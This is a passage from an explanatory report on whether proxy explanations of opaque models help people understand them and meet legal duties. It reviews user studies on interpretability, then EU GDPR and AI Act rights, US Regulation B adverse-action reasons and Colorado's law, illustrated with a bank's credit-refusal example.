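|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Corrected the mistake less |
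| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The last two experiments support this, because the difference disappeared when people had to think about the apartment first or when a message pointed out what was odd. Another possible cause is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who understood the formula would have guessed a high price and may then have stuck to it. But the fourth experiment left out this step and the problem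 remained, so guessing first can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments are strong evidence about the effect of showing a formula, since nothing else varied. They are weaker evidence about choosing between interpretable and opaque models, because the model was always a linear regression, even when participants couldn't see the formula. Professionals or people using a decision tree might also behave differently.

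### Understanding a model through a proxy

To test proxies directly, Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, then imitated each network with a decision tree and a weighted sum. Participants saw one kind of proxy or a mixture of both, and made 40 predictions of the network's decisions, sometimes with the proxy in view and sometimes from memory. The experimenters chose the cases so that each proxy agreed with the network 90% of the time and guessing would be right half the time.

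With the tree in view, participants predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were correct 63.9% of the time for both. Someone who read the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, so misreading the tree caused more errors than the tree's imperfect imitation of the network did.

For people who saw the weighted sum, having it in view made no significant difference. They may have already learned the weights, since they did better from memory on wine than people who had seen the tree (72.3%). But on mushrooms they scored only 65.6% with the weights in view. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the mushroom data were less linear. Neither kind of proxy was best for both tasks.

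Participants then had to change one feature to reverse the network's decision, which they found much harder. This is similar to what a rejected applicant needs to know. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time if they had learned the weights and 26.8% if they had learned the tree. On mushrooms, the type of proxy made no significant difference.

These figures probably overstate how well the general public would do, because the experimenters excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test. Every group in the study also saw a proxy, so it can't measure how much the proxies helped overall.

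A proxy can also mislead people if it points to the wrong features. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted wiggly curves into two classes. Each curve contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A coloured band showed participants where to look. Baer and colleagues shifted the band so that it covered all or only part of the right place:

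| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions of the AI's decision | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations with 70% or 55% overlap were almost useless. The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was too uncertain to interpret. Overlap measures whether an explanation points to the right part of the input, not how often a proxy's output matches the model's, so these percentages do not show how much fidelity a proxy needs.

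Even with perfect explanations (100% overlap), some participants did little better than guessing, though others did very well. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that measure explainability by asking for ratings, as Herm and colleagues did with medical students, because people may not notice that a faulty explanation has failed to help them.

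The form of an explanation can also matter. Counterfactual explanations usually give a single value, such as $1,000 less debt, but an interval version gives a range. In a user study with tabular data, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that the interval version significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, while the usual version did not. A range may help because it gives people more information about where the model's decision changes.

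### Do explanations improve decisions?

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, asked 559 people to judge how likely real defendants were to reoffend before trial. Each participant judged 30 defendants. Most also saw a risk score from a boosted-tree model, and some of these saw an explanation of the score. The explanations were either SHAP lists or three counterfactual examples, such as a similar defendant with fewer convictions whom the model would classify as low risk.

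Ibrahim and colleagues scored each judgement as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted chance and what happened, so a perfect score is 1:

| Information in addition to the defendant's profile | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (calculated from the reported gains) | about 0.71 |
| Risk score | 0.76 |
| Risk score and full SHAP list | 0.76 |
| Risk score and most important SHAP features | 0.75 |
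| Risk score and varied counterfactuals | 0.75 |
| Risk score and counterfactuals that changed only three features | 0.74 |

The risk score improved people's judgements, but adding an explanation did not improve them further. The model alone scored 0.80, better than any group. Most groups rated their explanations at least moderately useful, but people who found them more useful did not make better predictions. One participant complained that the counterfactuals showed how the model could have decided differently but not why it made the decision it did.

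Explanations did seem to help with some narrower tasks. Only people who saw varied counterfactuals could tell how accurate the model had been, and only they did better than the group with no explanation when the model was wrong. Only people who saw the full SHAP list could tell how fair the model had been. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested many combinations of explanation and outcome, so one or two of these results could be due to chance.

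*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance.

### What people prefer

People may want explanations even if they don't use them well. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. On average, participants rated the importance of being able to understand an AI's decisions at about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave higher ratings when more was at stake or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

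In two of the studies, participants had to choose a point on a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. But an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however explainable it is, so the scale probably pushed participants towards accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more important.

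Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, gave 468 people a more realistic choice, asking them to imagine choosing a system for an organisation. The options were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85%, and an opaque one with 95%. Judging by the average and spread of the answers, about a third of people chose each one. People choosing a system for diagnosing eye disease leaned more towards accuracy than those choosing one for hiring, lending or criminal justice.

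About a third of these participants were therefore willing to give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for full transparency. On most tabular data the loss of accuracy is much smaller, so more people might choose the interpretable model if they knew how small it is. However, they would be choosing it to gain understanding, and people in the experiments above often didn't gain it.

### Auditors and developers

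One reply to these findings is that interpretable models are mainly useful to auditors and developers, who have more time than ordinary users and know what to look for. The discussion by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues supports this. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's formula and seeing that it would overprice extra bathrooms. The same formula distracted their participants from the mistake. The researchers write that detailed debugging would have been harder with an opaque model.

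Similarly, in Rudin's work on manhole fires, engineers who could read the models helped find errors in the data. But in both cases the evidence comes from the people who built the models, and there was no comparison group. Proxies can help developers too, as LIME did with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

Expertise does not guarantee that people will use explanations well. Most of the practitioners whom Krishna and colleagues surveyed had no principled way to handle conflicting explanations. An interpretable model would spare them that problem, and researchers could test whether it also helps them catch more faults. They could plant the same faults in an interpretable model and an opaque one, give one group of auditors the interpretable model and another group the opaque model with a proxy, and count how many faults each group finds.

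## What do explanation duties require, and does a proxy's explanation meet them?

Privacy law in the European Union and credit law in the United States both entitle people to an explanation of some automated decisions and require that explanation to match the system that made the decision. Neither bans proxies, but a bank that uses one to explain a refusal must be able to show that the proxy's reasons were also the original model's reasons.

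### The European right to an explanation

Suppose the bank also lends in Europe. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 permits such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

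Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought European law probably required only a general overview of how a system works. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

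The case began when an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But this information suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that the information did not match the facts, and asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

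The CJEU made several points that matter for opaque models:

- The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.
- She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
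- A court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Austrian court must still decide what would be enough in CK's case, but the CJEU's interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

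The phone operator had refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the score. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a German court asked whether Article 22 covers a company that only supplies a score, when another company "relies heavily" on that score (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that it does.

### Interpretable models and proxies under the GDPR

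If the bank uses a small tree or a rule list, that model is the procedure the bank applied, so an explanation taken from it passes the first test. The explanation may still be too hard to understand. Hoadley's scorecard had 162 point values, and an applicant who received all of them would have little more than a complex formula. The bank would have to pick out the parts that mattered to that applicant and put them in plain words.

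A proxy is usually easier to put into words, but the bank did not apply the proxy's procedure to anyone. The argument for using one is that any concise account of a large network has to simplify, and a proxy does so systematically. The CJEU cited official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to describe its criteria and need not disclose the full algorithm.

Whether that argument works depends on what the proxy leaves out. Suppose the network refuses applicants whose debts exceed about 40% of their income, with the exact limit varying between 38% and 43% depending on other details. The proxy "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income" is a fair outline of this procedure. But the proxy from the earlier example, which used rent in place of income, describes a different procedure. The Austrian court could not tell from a fidelity score alone which kind of proxy it had.

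In CK's case, the explanation also conflicted with the decision. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result of the "actual" profiling and why that result differed from the one it had given her. If the bank's proxy would have approved an applicant whom the network refused, the proxy's explanation has the same defect.

Some of the methods described earlier avoid the problem. When an applicant is refused under a rule in the readable part of a hybrid model, that rule is the procedure applied. A born-again tree is a harder case because the conditions on an applicant's path guarantee the forest's refusal, but other conditions might also guarantee it. The judgment does not address which of several true explanations a company should give.

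### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU's suggestion about changes in a person's data closely matches the counterfactual explanations mentioned earlier, such as telling an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have been enough. To find one, the bank queries the network itself with altered versions of the application, usually looking for the smallest change that works. If *x* is the original application and *f* is the network, the bank looks for the altered application *x*′ that minimises

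*d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = "approve"

where *d* measures how different the two applications are. A common choice is

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ| / *s*ⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is how much feature *j* typically varies between applicants. Dividing by *s*ⱼ stops features with large numbers, such as income, from dominating.

For example, suppose the network approves anyone whose debts are at most 40% of their income. An applicant earns $50,000 and owes $22,000, which is 44%. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and debts by $4,000, three of the possible counterfactuals are:

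| Change that would lead to approval | Total change in dollars | Distance *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Debts $2,000 lower | $2,000 | 0.50 |
| Income $5,000 higher | $5,000 | 0.25 |
| Debts $1,000 lower and income $2,500 higher | $3,500 | 0.375 |

The change in debts is the smallest in dollars, but the change in income is the smallest by the other measure. All three are true, and the bank has to choose which to give, though it could give more than one.

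A counterfactual has an important advantage over a proxy's explanation under the "actually applied" test because it is a statement about the network, and anyone with access to the network can check it by running the altered application. A counterfactual taken from a proxy may not hold for the network. For example, the rent proxy might approve an application with a higher rent that the network would still refuse.

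However, a counterfactual describes only the network's decisions on two applications. It doesn't establish that the network would approve every application with even lower debts, or that the bank will still be using the same network when the applicant reapplies. It may also leave out data the network used. In the example, the applicant would learn that debts and income mattered, but not whether the network also used their address. The CJEU requires that people be able to understand which of their data a company used, so the bank would probably also have to list the data it used.

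A true counterfactual can also fail to help someone contest a decision, and the CJEU considers such help the main purpose of the right. If the network allowed men debts of up to 45% of income but women only 40%, the applicant above could correctly conclude that $2,000 less debt would have been enough. To contest the decision, she would also need to know that the network would have approved a man with the same finances. The CJEU refers to changes in "the personal data taken into account", which would include her sex if the network used it.

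The Austrian court's expert had proposed giving CK a much longer list of information, including the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company could read most of this directly from an additive scorecard. A neural network has no fixed value for each factor, so the company would have to estimate one with a method such as SHAP. The CJEU did not adopt the list as a minimum requirement.

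### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act provides a second right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*.

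Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover a decision by a loan officer who considers the network's score along with other evidence. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), interprets this to mean that Article 86 gives way whenever the GDPR right applies. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 may also have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

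BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also guide the interpretation of Article 86, because that article and the GDPR provision both use the word "meaningful" and are meant to protect fundamental rights. That is plausible, but the texts are less alike than BEUC suggests. The GDPR refers to the "logic involved", whereas Article 86 refers to the system's role and the decision's main elements. A court could decide that Article 86 requires less detail about how the model works, which would make a proxy's rough outline easier to accept.

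In July 2026, the EU delayed much of the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, so the date on which that right takes effect depends on how several provisions fit together:

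1. The AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms. No exception postpones Article 86, so it formally applies already.
2. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 6, which classifies the systems on the Annex III list as high-risk, does not apply to them until 2 December 2027.
3. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before that date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date onwards.

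The second step is open to the objection that the Annex III list identifies the systems well enough without Article 6. The third step is harder to dispute, because any system that makes a decision before December 2027 must have entered service before then, and it cannot yet have undergone a significant change "from that date". On this reading, Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027. A court might instead treat the exemption as covering only the technical duties of high-risk systems, as SRD Rechtsanwälte summarise it, but Article 111(2) refers to the whole regulation.

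The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. If the bank puts its network into service in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, its applicants may never get a right under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. Rejected applicants can already use the GDPR, which the exemption doesn't affect.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

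US law imposes a narrower duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, requires in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

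The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. If "age of automobile" was a real reason, the lender must name it, even if its connection with repaying a loan isn't clear. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, although the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

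For a scoring system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 115:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 45 | −25 |
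| Debts | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Income | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Total | 85 | 118 | −33 |

The applicant fell short on credit history and debts, so those are the principal reasons. Income cannot be one, because the applicant scored slightly better on it than people who passed.

The other method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. If those averages were 48, 38 and 44, the shortfalls would be 28, 8 and 9 points, and income would replace debts as the second-largest reason. The rule therefore allows different answers for the same applicant even when the model is completely readable. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either official method.

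### When a proxy supplies the reasons

Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network that scores applicants on the same scale. The network doesn't give points for each factor, so the bank trains an additive proxy to imitate its scores. For this applicant, the proxy gives the same 20, 30 and 35 points as before, and the bank again names credit history and debts.

The notice is correct only if the network treated the applicant in much the same way. To keep the example simple, suppose the network's score can also be split into points, with the same averages among applicants who just passed:

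| Model | Credit history | Debts | Income | Total | Largest shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 20 | 30 | 35 | 85 | Credit history (25), debts (10) |
| Network, first possibility | 20 | 40 | 35 | 95 | Credit history (25) |
| Network, second possibility | 44 | 30 | 11 | 85 | Income (22), debts (10) |

In the first case, the notice wrongly lists debts as a reason. The bank would at least have a warning, because the proxy's total differs from the network's by 10 points, as much as the whole shortfall on debts. In the second case, the totals match exactly, but the notice names credit history, which made almost no difference, and omits the most important reason.

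Other errors matter less under Regulation B. If the proxy caps debts at 40% of income and the network caps them at 45%, the proxy misdescribes the procedure but may still name the right factor. A proxy could therefore be good enough for a US notice but not for an explanation under the GDPR. The proxy that used rent in place of income would meet neither requirement, since the network did not use rent.

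SHAP can extend the first official method to a network. If the baseline is the group of applicants who just passed, then for an additive scorecard each factor's SHAP value equals the applicant's points minus the group's average. In the original example, the values would be −25, −10 and +2. For a network, the values also depend on how SHAP divides interaction effects and, when factors are correlated, on how the software fills in missing values. The commentary doesn't discuss SHAP or settle whether SHAP's results would count as substantially similar.

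A hybrid model can make the choice easier. Under the commentary, a lender that combines a scoring system with a human assessment must draw its reasons from whichever part the applicant failed. By the same logic, the reasons for a hybrid's refusal must come from either the readable rules or the opaque model, depending on which one made the decision.

### Withdrawn guidance and Colorado's law

The CFPB had issued two circulars about these duties. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), said that a lender may not make credit decisions with an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for them. A footnote addressed proxies and similar methods almost directly, warning that after-the-fact explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them.

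In the second circular (2023), the CFPB concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when those reasons were not accurate or specific.

The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. The withdrawal removed the agency's explicit warning about approximate explanations, but it did not change Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted. The commentary still requires reasons that the lender actually considered. Under the instructions for the sample forms, a lender still can't comply by ticking the closest reason on the form if that reason was not the factor it used, as CustomsMobile's copy of the Federal Reserve's parallel rule shows.

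Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a different kind of duty. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes.

A proxy is little help with the duty to show customers the data used in a decision about them. If the bank's network uses 300 inputs and the proxy tree uses five, a list taken from the tree would leave out 295. The bank can meet the duty by giving the customer the network's inputs, without explaining how the network works. The customer could then spot a debt that belongs to someone else, which a proxy or a counterfactual might not reveal. But even if all 300 inputs were correct, the list wouldn't tell the customer which of them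 led to the refusal.

### Why robots often fall outside these rights

The GDPR's conditions fit a refused loan much better than most of what robots do. One condition is that the decision must be solely automated. A surgical robot that a surgeon steers doesn't meet it, and a security robot that alerts a guard, who then decides whether to stop someone, doesn't seem to either. The SCHUFA ruling makes the security robot's case less certain, because a guard who nearly always follows the robot's advice resembles a lender who relies heavily on a score.

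The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A delivery robot makes many small decisions every second, and steering around a pedestrian normally has no lasting effect on them. A self-driving car that hits someone does affect them, but it is unclear whether its failure to brake is the kind of decision the GDPR covers. The GDPR's introductory text describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as their work or finances, while the car may only have classified an object on the road. Article 15 also concerns personal data, and a robot that measures distances with a laser may hold none about the person it struck.

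Some robots would qualify more easily. If a security robot recognised a person's face, classified them as a threat and locked them out of their workplace without involving a guard, the case would look much like a loan refusal.

For most machines, the EU relies on safety law instead. The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in machinery, but the Omnibus moved them into the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety standards for machines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), only a few articles of the AI Act will apply directly to such systems, and Article 86 is not among them. The European Commission must write the new machinery requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

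The new rules have to reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These duties mainly help manufacturers, users and inspectors prevent and investigate accidents. They don't give an injured pedestrian a personal right to an explanation.

A decision tree that controls a robot could be useful evidence under such rules, because inspectors can examine the policy that moves the machine. A tree that only imitates the robot's network is weaker evidence. Bastani and colleagues, for example, found a flaw in their Pong tree that the network did not share, and a network could equally have a flaw that its tree lacks. A manufacturer that relied on the tree would still need to test the network, especially where the two disagree.

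### Checks that would make a proxy acceptable

A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a proxy's explanation is right. CK had reason to be suspicious because the phone operator had refused her even though the company's information suggested good credit. If a proxy reproduces the network's refusals but relies on the wrong factors, its explanations will look consistent, and the applicant will see no reason to complain.

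In its proposals for Article 86, BEUC wants official guidelines under which organisations would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain one. People could then complain to a regulator if the explanation pointed to a breach of the AI Act. These steps would help people who receive no explanation or an obviously poor one, but would do much less for someone who receives a clear but false explanation, unless the regulator also compared it with the model.

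European data-protection authorities could examine the bank's network and its proxy together, even if the applicant never saw either. Under the GDPR, they can demand all the information they need for their work. The CJEU also ruled that a company that considers its explanation a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

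The bank should first check whether the proxy and the opaque model give the same decision for the applicant, since they can disagree on an individual case even when overall fidelity is high. If they disagree, the bank should not use the proxy's explanation.

The authority should then test the stated reasons on the network itself. In the earlier example, the notice named credit history and debts. The authority could replace both with values typical of applicants who just passed, leave income alone, and run the altered application through the network:

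- If the proxy was right, the new score is 45 + 40 + 35 = 120. This is above the pass mark of 115, so the two reasons account for the refusal.
- In the second possibility, where income was the main problem, the score is 45 + 40 + 11 = 96. The network still refuses, so the notice has left out something important.
- In the first possibility, the score is again 120, although debts played no part. To catch this error, the authority also has to change each factor separately. Improving debts alone leaves the score at 95, so debts should not be on the notice.

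But changing one factor at a time can miss a real reason. Suppose the network refuses anyone who has either high debts or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one would not reverse the refusal, and might not even change the score. The authority should therefore test each factor before and after correcting the others. It should also avoid testing combinations that no real applicant would have.

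These tests take only a few queries per applicant, so the bank could run them before sending each notice. They partly answer Rudin's objection that no one knows which of a proxy's explanations are wrong. The proxy would suggest possible reasons and help word them, but the evidence for them would come from the network. If an explanation failed, an employee could look for another by querying the network directly.

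A bank can also choose a proxy that makes its model look better than it is, so the authority should select the test cases itself instead of relying on the bank's examples. It could draw them at random from the applicants whom the network declined, and compare the results for different groups. If 1% of the bank's explanations were wrong, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A sample with no errors would be good evidence that errors are rare, but an applicant who contests a refusal still needs a check of their own case.

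None of this is possible unless the bank keeps the exact inputs and the version of the network that made the decision. Banks retrain their models, and a newer network might refuse the same applicant for other reasons. The expert in CK's case wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate. If such a list contained other people's personal data, the CJEU's ruling would require the company to give those data to the authority or court, which could compare the scores and then decide how much to show CK.
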